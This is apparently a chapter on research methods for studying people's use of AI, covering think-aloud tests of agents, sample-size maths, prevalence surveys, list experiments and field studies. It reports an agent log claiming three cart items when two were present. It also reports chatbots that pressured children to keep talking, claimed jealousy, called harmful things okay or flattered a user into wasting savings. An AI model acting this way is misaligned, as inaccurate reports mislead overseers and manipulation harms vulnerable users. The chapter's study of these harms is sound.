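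A chatbot log already contains some of the user's thoughts, but people word their prompts for a reader. One of Ramesh and colleagues' participants said they might normally call a feeling in the throat "uncomfortable", but with the chatbot they had to think of "all the other descriptive words." Choosing words this way is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, and it may well change how people understand their symptoms. Any such change is part of normal use, since people write prompts at home too. The study adds only the speech, which revealed that "what are migraines?" was a test.

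### When an agent moves too fast

A computer-use agent is an AI that clicks and types in other software to carry out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the user after each reply, it can take several steps while a person is still commenting on the first.

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, had 14 employees of a technology company design how an agent should behave on a coffee chain's website. Participants then ran their designs on the live site, using a real account with payment details, while the researchers encouraged them to think aloud. They had to follow both the web page and a chat panel where the agent described its actions. Many missed quick steps such as adding an item to the cart, and seven could not accurately recall what the agent had done. One expected a single item at the checkout and found four. Another, who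 had turned off the preview of the agent's actions, did not realise the agent had put four croissants in the cart.

When the preview was on, it showed each action for five seconds before the agent took it. Ericsson and Simon estimated that people need 8 to 10 seconds to store a new item in long-term memory. Their estimate is rough, but it may explain why someone could watch every step an agent takes and still be unable to describe those steps ten minutes later.

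Speaking may have made this worse, but without a silent comparison group, Liang and colleagues could not measure how much attention speaking took. The split screen also seems to cause problems on its own. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on web pages designed to trick users into unwanted choices. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed something because the screen changed so quickly.

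Researchers therefore need to compare what people say with what the agent did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) encouraged 12 technology workers to think aloud while running several agent tasks at once. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order, read in the agent's log that all three items were in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Participants working with the agent got 10 of 12 attempts wrong on a harder task, which was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

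Seven participants in Liang and colleagues' study paused the agent to catch up. Requiring everyone to pause would produce much fuller commentary, but on a slower product than the one people use. Alternatively, a researcher can let the agent run at full speed and then replay the recording, stopping at each important action to ask whether the person had seen it. Some people will claim to have noticed things they missed, so it is better to ask what was in the cart before playing the recording.

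### Doubts without checks

People may also doubt an AI's work without acting on their doubts. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data work each complete three tasks making charts with ChatGPT. The procedure did not include asking participants to think aloud. The researchers kept the chat logs, recorded audio and screens, collected ratings after each task, and interviewed participants at the end about their overall impressions.

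Eight of the 20 participants expressed scepticism about ChatGPT. One said it would "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong." Yet across 60 sessions, Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data, such as asking ChatGPT for its equations. Problems occurred in 26 of the sessions, in which at least one chart was hard or impossible to use, or the participant wrote down a false conclusion.

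A remark from a closing interview about overall impressions may reflect doubt that the person felt during the session and ignored, or an opinion about AI that they already held and did not think of while a clean-looking chart was on the screen. Ericsson and Simon distrusted this sort of general report. A think-aloud study could have helped to distinguish between the two explanations. The count of checks came from what people typed, so it would miss anyone who silently compared a chart with the data.

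Novices may also have had little reason to act on a doubt. When participants asked ChatGPT to make a cluttered chart more readable, 11 of 16 attempts failed. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to fact-check an article and gave them an AI checker, the underlying data and a tool for building charts. These participants did check the AI's conclusions, mostly by making their own charts. The two groups differed in too many ways for a firm comparison, but people probably check more when checking is the task and they have the means to do it.

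### How many people are enough?

The studies of health chatbots, agents and charts had between 12 and 20 participants each. To see what such numbers can reveal, suppose that a problem has a probability *p* of appearing in any one person's session. The chance that it does not appear is 1 − *p*. If the sessions are independent, the chance that it appears in none of *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

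1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that *p*, the probability that one participant reveals a given problem, averaged 0.31 across a set of usability projects. At that rate, five people have a 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84%, chance of revealing the problem, which is the basis of the popular advice that five users are enough. For a 95% chance, the number of people needed is *n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*), the solution to (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

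| Share of sessions with the problem | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | Chance with 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 14% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

A think-aloud study with five users is enough to find a confusing button, but it will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand. In a chatbot with 900 million weekly users, such a harm would affect 900,000 people. Ramesh and colleagues stopped hearing new themes after 12 sessions, which is a good sign that they had covered the common difficulties. But 12 sessions have only an 11% chance of including someone with a problem that affects one user in a hundred.

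More participants won't help if the harm cannot occur within the session. Someone who comes to believe over several months that a chatbot is conscious will not do so during an hour-long video call, so the chance of observing this, *p*, is effectively zero. For errors that can occur within an hour, researchers can raise *p* by planting them in the AI's output, as Dissanayake and colleagues did in a later experiment with a coding agent. This shows researchers how people handle errors, but not how often people encounter them.

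The same formula gives an upper limit on how common a harm could be when it appears in none of *n* sessions. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. For small *p*, this is about 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no cases among 300 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. With no cases among 15 people, it could be as high as 18% (the shortcut gives 20%), so finding no cases in a small study is weak evidence of safety. Estimating how common a harm is requires a survey of a representative sample.

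### Different users, different observers

The formula uses one value of *p* for everyone, but some people are more likely than others to encounter a given problem. When the health chatbot replaced participants' words with medical terms, four of the five participants aged 65 or over lost confidence that it had understood them, while no younger participant did. A study that recruited only young technology workers might have missed this problem.

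Suppose a problem affects 20% of older users and 1% of younger ones, and the product has equal numbers of each. Five people chosen at random from all users have a 43% chance of revealing it, while five younger users have a 5% chance. The formula works in both cases, but the second result applies only to younger users.

Problems also differ in how often they appear. If half of a product's problems appear in 60% of sessions and the other half in 2%, the average is still 31%. Five people would then find about 54% of the problems, compared with 84% if every problem appeared in 31% of sessions, and most of the problems they missed would be rare ones. If the rare problems are also the dangerous ones, a long list of findings can make a product seem safer than it is.

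Evaluators also have to notice the problems that occur in a session. For *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators study recordings of the same four sessions. Of the 93 problems they listed in total, only 20% were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by just one. If an evaluator overlooks half of the occurrences of a problem, the chance of finding it with one participant falls from 31% to 15.5%, and with five participants from 84% to 57%.

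Adding a second evaluator may therefore help more than adding a few participants. It helps most if the two make their lists separately, so that each can catch what the other missed. In the health study, two coders worked independently and settled their differences by discussion, but did not calculate how often they had agreed. With AI products, observers may also disagree about what counts as a problem. When P13 followed the chatbot's question about lifestyle, one observer might have seen a user losing control of the conversation and another a helpful suggestion.

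### Fifteen people and a medical device

Regulators of medical devices accept small usability tests as evidence of safety. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a manufacturer's final test include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If both patients and nurses will operate an infusion pump, that means at least 30 people. Participants use the finished device in realistic conditions, and the test must cover every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm.

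Some evidence supports the choice of 15 participants. In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested a program on 60 people and then repeatedly drew smaller groups from them at random. Groups of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but one group found only 55%. Every group of 15 found at least 90%.

A test of this kind can show that the manufacturer looked for common, serious errors in every group of users and investigated those that occurred. One dangerous mistake matters even if 14 other people avoided it, because the manufacturer has to find its cause and decide whether to change the design. But the test can't show that the error rate is low. Even if all 15 patients in a test set the correct dose, the error rate among patients in general could still be 18%.

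The FDA does not accept thinking aloud in this final test, because it does not reflect actual use, but says the technique may be useful earlier, while the design can still change. A company could divide its testing of an AI product the same way, using think-aloud sessions to find out why people miss errors and silent sessions to see whether they still miss them after a redesign. The results would go out of date sooner than those for a device with fixed controls, such as an infusion pump, because a chatbot can give the next patient a different answer to the same question, and a model update can change the answers for everyone.

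## Surveys that measure how common a harm or misuse is

A prevalence survey estimates what share of a population has had a particular experience, such as receiving dangerous advice from a chatbot. Researchers define the population, question a sample of it and generalise from the answers.

An opinion poll measures what people believe, including what they believe about other people. In June 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who turn to them for support. Of 3,488 respondents, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt lonely people and 19% thought they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Someone can hold either view without having used a chatbot. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) found that most users recalled no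 bad experience with generative AI, while non-users were more likely to recall a bad one than a good one.

A satisfaction score measures how pleased people are with a product, so it can be high even among people the product has harmed. For example, a user who spends their savings on a worthless patent because a chatbot praised the idea may still rate the chatbot highly.

### Who answers and what they are asked

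In a probability sample, researchers invite people at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* drew on two panels that recruit US households this way. Many online panels are cheaper and accept anyone who signs up. For *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025) surveyed 776 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 88% already used language models for everyday learning. People who earn money from online tasks probably use AI more than other people do, so this figure is a poor guide to the general public.

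A random sample can also mislead if many people don't answer. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* had a completion rate of 58.4%. If 20% of the people who complete such a survey report a harm, the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 12%, if nobody else was harmed, to 53%, if everybody else was. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but people in a crisis may well be less willing to fill in a questionnaire. For children, results can also depend on whether researchers ask the child or a parent. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

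Questions work best with a fixed recall period. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked how often people had received false or inaccurate answers from chatbots in the past 30 days, and 81% reported at least one. A company could repeat this question after an update to see whether the figure fell. If the question asked whether people had "ever" received a false answer, the figure could hardly fall, even if the product improved. Both questions count only the errors people noticed.

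A survey that asks about "harm" leaves each person to decide what the word means. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 7 of 115 people (6%) reported harm or negative outcomes from AI advice. With so few cases, the true share among similar people could be from about 3% to 12%. ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025) reports that two-thirds of people in a large UK survey had experienced AI-generated harms, a category that included false information, fraud and deepfakes. Someone who saw one fake photograph could count as harmed in the second survey, but probably wouldn't have mentioned it in the first.

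Specific wording reduces this problem. The US youth surveys asked about "advice or help" when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", which a 12-year-old can answer without knowing whether they have an anxiety disorder. Product categories also need specific definitions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) describes a survey of 1,060 US teenagers that defined an AI companion as a digital friend or character to talk with, and included ChatGPT. According to a presentation by Robb, 758 of them were users by that definition. An Australian survey that counted only apps marketed as companions found that 8% of children had used one.

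Some experiences, such as dependence, are too complicated to measure with a single question, so researchers combine several questions into a scale. Before using it, they should test whether people understand the questions, whether the same person scores similarly a few weeks later, and whether the scores agree with other evidence. Many of the AI dependence scales in use have not passed that last test.

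### Harmful experiences among Australian children

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better recent attempts to measure harmful experiences with AI. The researchers surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. They recruited the children through their parents from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and other characteristics.

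They then weighted the answers to correct the remaining imbalances. Children outside the major cities made up 24.7% of the sample but 28.9% of the population. Weighting on this characteristic alone would count each of them as 28.9 / 24.7, or about 1.17 children, and each city child as about 0.94.

Of the 1,950 children, 1,539 had used an AI assistant or companion. The researchers asked them whether an AI had "ever" done a series of specific things, and 20% reported at least one.

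| What the AI did | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Tried to make the child keep talking | 8% |
| Suggested that it was the only "person" who really understood them | 5% |
| Suggested that something that might hurt them was okay | 4% |
| Called them mean names or said mean things | 4% |
| Said it was jealous of their friends or family | 3% |

A child can report that a chatbot claimed to be jealous without judging whether this was harmful. Herbert and colleagues therefore call such interactions "potentially" harmful. Some may have been harmless, since a child might count a routine follow-up question as an attempt to keep them talking. The researchers also did not know whether children who received nude images had asked for them.

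A random sample of this size would give the 20% figure a margin of error of about two percentage points. This sample was not random, and weighting by region or age cannot correct for differences between families who join survey panels and those who do not. Children may also have hidden things from the parent who signed them up. Still, the survey is good evidence that such experiences are fairly common among young users in Australia. A question about the past month would have been more useful for tracking change.

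A US survey of 3,466 teenagers aged 13 to 17 found much higher rates. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports that 47.1% had experienced at least one of the 13 risks studied by Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, and that 13.0% had been exposed to suicidal messages. The article describes the 47.1% as a share of all the teenagers surveyed in one place and as a share of chatbot users in another. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had used a chatbot, so if the 47.1% refers to all of them, the rate among users would be 78%.

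The two surveys also differ on who is most at risk. In the US, 13-year-olds, boys and heterosexual teenagers reported most of the harms more often than others did, and the researchers called the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive. In Australia, age made little difference, and 31% of gay, bisexual and other sexually diverse users reported a harmful interaction, compared with 16% of straight users, although the first group had only 86 users. Differences in country, questions and product may explain the different results. Some teenagers also choose alarming answers as a joke, and if younger boys do this more often, they would appear to suffer more harm than they do.

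### When most reports of a harm are false

Suppose that in a survey of 10,000 people, everyone who has suffered a harm says so, and 2% of those who have not suffered it also tick "yes", through carelessness or mischief. The results would depend on how common the harm is.

| True rate | True reports | False reports | Reported rate | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 160 | 21.6% | 7% |
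| 5% | 500 | 190 | 6.9% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 200 | 2.0% | 98% |

If 2% of respondents falsely report a harm, the estimate barely changes when the harm is common. But if the harm affects only 0.5% of people, the measured rate is about five times the true rate, and about four in five of the people who report the harm never experienced it. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of false reports grows in proportion. Margins of error, such as the 1.6 points that Pew Research Center (2026) gives for a survey of 5,119 adults, don't account for false reports. They cover only random variation in who was sampled.

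False reports can also hide progress. If a company halved the true rate from 0.5% to 0.25%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.5% to 2.2%, and the company might conclude that its safety work had failed.

Careless answering is common enough in online surveys to be a practical concern. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), 60 of 600 participants failed at least one attention check, a question with an obvious right answer. The researchers removed another eight for straight-lining, or giving the same response to a series of questions. Attention checks don't reliably identify false reports of harm, since participants can fail one without reporting a harm they never suffered, or pass and still misread a later question.

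Researchers can estimate the rate of false reports by asking about something impossible. In a UK survey of students, Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, asked which of five AI tools they had used, all of them invented. If a share *f* of people claim an impossible experience, and just as many unharmed people falsely report the harm, then:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

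With a reported rate of 2.49% and an *f* of 2%, this gives the correct 0.5%. An *f* of 1.5% would give 1.0%, and an *f* of 2.4% would give 0.1%. The correction is therefore too sensitive to *f* to be much use for very rare harms, but it can still show that a reported figure may be too high. For example, Thorn, a child-safety organisation, found that 1 in 25 teenagers said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude. If 2% of the teenagers who had not been victims carelessly answered that they had, about half of those reports would be false.

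A better remedy is to ask everyone who reports a rare harm what happened and when, and to have two people judge the descriptions independently. The survey then becomes a way to find people to interview. This follow-up removes many false reports, but it misses people who were harmed but answered no, such as someone who still believes a chatbot helped them discover new physics.

### Counting people who won't confess

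Surveys can undercount misuse because people who have done something wrong have a reason to deny it. A list experiment can make it safer to answer honestly, because respondents don't reveal their individual answers to the sensitive question.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. They gave a control group four harmless statements, such as having received a top mark in any subject, and asked only how many were true. Another group saw the same four statements plus "You had cheated in assignments or tests by using the ChatGPT". A student who answered "two" might or might not have cheated. But if the first group averaged 1.80 and the second 2.04, the extra 0.24 would have to come from the fifth statement, so about 24% of students would have cheated.

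Nguyen and Goto's actual estimate was 23.7%. When they asked the control group directly, only 9.6% admitted to cheating.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets which list, so the groups would otherwise have the same average. Newton instead opened the two versions of the survey in separate batches of about 100 people, which makes this less certain.
- People count the sensitive statement honestly. This fails if all the harmless statements are true of someone, because the highest possible count would expose them. Newton merged the answers "0" and "7" on a seven-statement list so that neither revealed anything.
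- Adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others. A student who is alarmed by a question about cheating might lower their whole count.

Participants also have to understand the task. Newton tested this with six statements, of which only the fifth, "I am a living human being", could be true. In a trial run, many participants entered 5, the statement's position in the list, instead of 1, the number of true statements. After rewriting the instructions, Newton estimated that 22% of students had used AI to cheat in the previous academic year.

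Careless answers can push a list estimate upwards. Random picks from 0 to 4 average 2, while random picks from 0 to 5 average 2.5. If 5% of people answer at random, they add 2.5 percentage points to the estimate even if nobody has cheated. Researchers can check for this with a placebo, an extra statement that is true of nobody and should add nothing to the average. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used the statement that the Sun rises in the west as a placebo in list experiments on AI models.

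List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124

This margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for a direct question to 500 people. To get a margin of 4 points, the list experiment would need about 4,800 people per group. Nguyen and Goto had three groups of roughly 460 because they also tested a statement about future cheating, so their estimate of 23.7% could easily be off by ten points. A list experiment is far too imprecise to measure a form of misuse that affects 0.5% of people.

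Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each person's answer with chance. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes its benefit as plausible deniability. In one version, each person privately rolls a die. They say "yes" if they roll a 1, "no" if they roll a 6, and tell the truth otherwise. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but one sixth of all answers are forced to be "yes" and two thirds are truthful, so:

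true rate = (share who say yes − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 30% say "yes", the estimate is 20%. With 500 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, much smaller than that of a list experiment with twice as many people. But researchers have to assume that people answer as the die requires. Someone who hasn't cheated may refuse to say "yes" after rolling a 1, which lowers the estimate.

The crosswise model avoids this by pairing the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency is known, such as being born in January or February. People say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that researchers often take the model's higher estimates of undesirable behaviour as a sign of greater honesty. It adds that the model is considered more prone to random answering than similar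 methods. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If 10% of people answered at random and nobody had done anything wrong, the estimate would still be 5%. A higher estimate from an indirect method may therefore be less accurate than a lower one from direct questioning.

### Surveys answered with AI

People who take surveys for money can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, the UK and Canada about this in July 2026. They asked 504 of them directly whether this statement was true: "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study."

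The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment. Each person counted the true statements on two lists, one of which was randomly chosen to include the sensitive statement. Everyone was therefore in the control group for one list and the treatment group for the other, which gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people. Participants had to complete a practice count correctly before starting.

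When asked directly, 11.3% of workers said they had used AI. The double list gave an estimate of 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 18.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that workers hid their AI use when asked directly. Perhaps few were ashamed of it. Unlike the Vietnamese statement, this one did not mention cheating, and some studies allow AI, so the estimate covers AI assistance in general and not only misuse.

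Donated ChatGPT histories gave a much higher figure than the survey. Of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68.4% had used it on a Prolific study at least once. About 63% of workers in the survey's population were weekly users, so if the same rate held among them, about 43% of all workers would have used AI on a study, even if nobody else ever had. Part of the gap may come from forgetting, which anonymity doesn't prevent. The 408 workers had made an average of more than 1,700 submissions each, and few people would remember getting help with one of them. The software that classified the chats also made mistakes, and across so many submissions, a few mistakes could cause a worker to be wrongly counted as having used AI.

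The histories showed AI assistance in 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. This is a minor problem for most surveys, because even if every assisted answer were wrong, an estimate of 20% would change by at most one percentage point. But a true rate of 0.5% could appear three times as high.

Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it when taking part in studies. A survey of dependence on AI may therefore get its least reliable answers from the most dependent people. If researchers exclude everyone they suspect of using AI to answer, they may remove the people they wanted to study.

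Researchers would also struggle to identify AI-assisted submissions. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers. Sixty assisted submissions broke an explicit ban on AI and reached a payment decision, and researchers approved payment for all of them.

### People who admit to secrecy

Workers often hide AI use from people they know, though they may have little to hide from an anonymous researcher. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 180 language model users on Prolific, and 112 of them (62%) said they had concealed their use. Their examples came from schoolwork, creative writing, paid work and their social lives.

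Someone who secretly asks a chatbot how to word a birthday message breaks no rule, so this result is not an estimate of misuse. The sample was also small and came from a single website, so the result is not a good estimate of how many users in general keep secrets. Participants received 40 cents for a basic response and another 20 cents for each additional case. This may have encouraged them to stretch the definition, though the extra payment would mainly affect the number of cases per person.

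In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked 300 users what they would do in various situations. For a general information search, 16% intended to conceal their use of AI even if someone asked directly, compared with 54% for five other kinds of task, including schoolwork and paid work. These are intentions, and people might behave differently if a real manager asked them. Still, an employer would probably learn more about AI use from an outside researcher's anonymous survey than by asking staff directly.

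### Does trust predict checking?

Surveys about overreliance often ask whether people trust AI, on the assumption that people who trust it more will check it less. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) tested this assumption with 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots frequently. Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it."

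The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17), where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean a perfect linear decline in checking as trust rose. Pyae concludes that the data rule out a moderate or strong tendency for trusting people to check less, and suggests that checking is a habit. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot but "always check the response."

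However, the result depends heavily on a few respondents. When Pyae removed five people who had given identical answers to all ten rating questions, the correlation moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" throughout appears both very trusting and very careful, which can hide a negative relationship among everyone else. The new correlation is still not statistically significant, but it is compatible with a modest negative relationship.

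Imprecise questions also weaken correlations. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to noise. In the standard model:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

If both questions had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.15, which even the original interval includes. Pyae acknowledges that single questions tend to weaken associations and recommends repeating the study with longer scales and records of behaviour.

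Records of behaviour matter most, because both sides of this correlation are self-reports. 67% of people agreed that they double-check, but some may have been describing how they think a sensible person behaves. The novices whom researchers recorded making charts with ChatGPT rarely tried to verify the data. A larger sample would not solve this problem with self-reports. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 people who matched the US population on age, income and other characteristics, but answers to a question about checking still show only what people say they do.

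Researchers can test people's descriptions of themselves more fairly by comparing them with something those people actually did. In a 2026 survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, people reported whether they understood the basics of AI and then judged 12 statements about it. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but on average they judged only 49% of the statements correctly. To test whether people's trust predicts whether they check answers, researchers would similarly have to give them answers that contain errors and record who checks them.

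## Observing people's everyday use of AI

In field observation, researchers watch people use an AI product where and when they would have used it anyway. An observer in a clinic can see a nurse photograph the same eye twice because the software rejected the first picture, even if the nurse would never think to mention it in an interview.

In a test on set tasks, researchers decide what people do, as when Ramesh and colleagues gave participants invented symptoms to ask a chatbot about. In a field experiment, people go about their ordinary lives, but chance decides which version of a product each of them gets. Field observers change neither the task nor the product, so they learn what happens but often can't be sure what caused it. (NIST, the US standards agency, uses the similar term "field testing" for a stage of evaluation in which recruited people try out an AI system.)

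Researchers can observe people in a real setting and still miss everyday use. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) describes a project in which researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that converses using generative AI. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and replied that it was "a happy little bot". The film shows that such failures occur, but because the researchers chose the toy and arranged the sessions, they could not learn how often children confide in a toy they have owned for six months, or whether a parent is usually listening. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) notes that research on children's actual interactions with these toys remains limited.

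### An accurate AI in Thai clinics

In contextual inquiry, the most direct form of field observation, user researchers go where people use a product, watch them and ask about what they have just done. They can ask "Why did you take that photograph again?" and may notice a dim room that the staff have got used to.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study a Google AI that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks to produce a result. Google's AI was more than 90% accurate and could in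 principle give a result in under ten minutes.

Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics to interview nurses and watch them screen patients. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had designed the AI to refuse photos below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of all the photos taken. A later article, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, gives a range of 8% to 39%. Patients whose photos were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and some nurses lost time retaking or editing photos. The AI also needed an internet connection, and slow connections held up the queue. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

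Interviews helped to explain why the AI mattered to the nurses. Several told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs ("They don't believe us") and said they hoped the AI would back them up. When the AI rejected a picture, they may therefore have lost that support as well as time.

The AI was accurate when it could see the eye. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics and found that it was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. It detected 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the same images. The AI remained accurate outside the laboratory, but the clinics lacked the laboratory's good photographs and fast connections. The screening ended in March 2020, before the field study came out, so these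 results aren't evidence that Google fixed the problems afterwards.

The field study led to one immediate change. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), a Google researcher explains that eye specialists began reviewing rejected pictures alongside the patient's medical records, rather than having every such patient sent for an examination. This saved some patients a needless journey, but it also restored some of the specialist work the AI was supposed to replace.

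Google's system later went into wide use in India. After it had screened 600,000 patients, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of about 1% of the photographs, drawn from 45 sites, in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. The system correctly classified 97.0% of severe cases and still referred the rest to a clinic. However, 596 of the 4,537 patients in the sample (13%) had photographs too poor to grade, and the accuracy figures appear to exclude them. Learning what happened to such patients would require following them through the clinic. Opportunities to do this are growing. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025) announced a plan to support about 1 million screenings in Thailand over ten years.

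### Office staff who did more with AI

Some effects of AI are harder to see because they build up over months. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed the company's internal message channels and held more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

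In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Ranganathan and Ye report that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Many sent prompts during lunch or meetings, and some sent a "quick last prompt" just before leaving their desks. Some realised only in hindsight that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

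Product managers and designers also began writing code with AI. Engineers then had to correct that code and coach the people who had written it, often through informal messages or a quick chat at someone's desk. This side effect on people other than the user probably wouldn't have shown up in a survey asking designers about their own AI use, or in the designers' AI chat logs.

In an interview for the university, Ye told Laura Counts what had surprised her most. People spoke of momentum and new abilities when they described particular moments of working with AI, but some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they reflected on their work as a whole. A survey could therefore find enthusiasm or strain, depending on whether its questions were about particular moments or work as a whole.

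The article's title claims more than the design can support. Ranganathan and Ye studied one company without a comparison group, and they learned about work before AI partly by asking people what had changed. New deadlines or staff shortages could also have lengthened the working day. The evidence of extra work for engineers is more convincing, because an observer can trace AI-written code to the engineer who has to repair it.

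### Diaries and prompts through the day

Observers can't easily follow people home, and much AI use is private or lasts only a minute. In a diary study, participants instead record their own use, as it happens or at the end of the day.

Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, studied 11 blind people using Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. For ten days, participants sent the researchers links to their conversations and noted what they had wanted, how well they knew the place and whether they were short of time. They also answered questions each evening and gave an interview at the end. The app's replies were more than ten times as long as what participants typed or said. The researchers could have learned this from logs, but participants' reflections helped them understand when it mattered. Participants wanted to switch to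 shorter answers when they were in a hurry, and they wanted a way to verify answers when the stakes were high.

Each participant had to submit at least 25 interactions, which would account for 275 of the study's 418 if everyone complied. The researchers had also taught participants ways to steer the app's answers and asked them to experiment. The diaries are therefore good evidence of the problems blind users run into and how they try to get around them, but poor evidence of how often they use the app or would try to steer it without encouragement.

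People also forget to fill in diaries. Experience sampling addresses this by prompting them on their phones several times a day with a short question, such as "Have you used a chatbot in the past hour, and what for?" They have to remember only an hour, but five prompts a day cover only 5 of about 16 waking hours, or 31%. If someone turns to a chatbot in distress once a week, randomly timed prompts in a two-week study would miss both occasions about 47% of the time (11/16 × 11/16). The method therefore suits frequent habits, such as checking a chatbot's answers, better than rare crises, though being asked about checking five times a day may remind people to check.

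### Chat logs from people with delusions

Chat logs record every message without anyone having to remember or write anything down. Researchers get them from users who donate their histories or from the companies that hold them.

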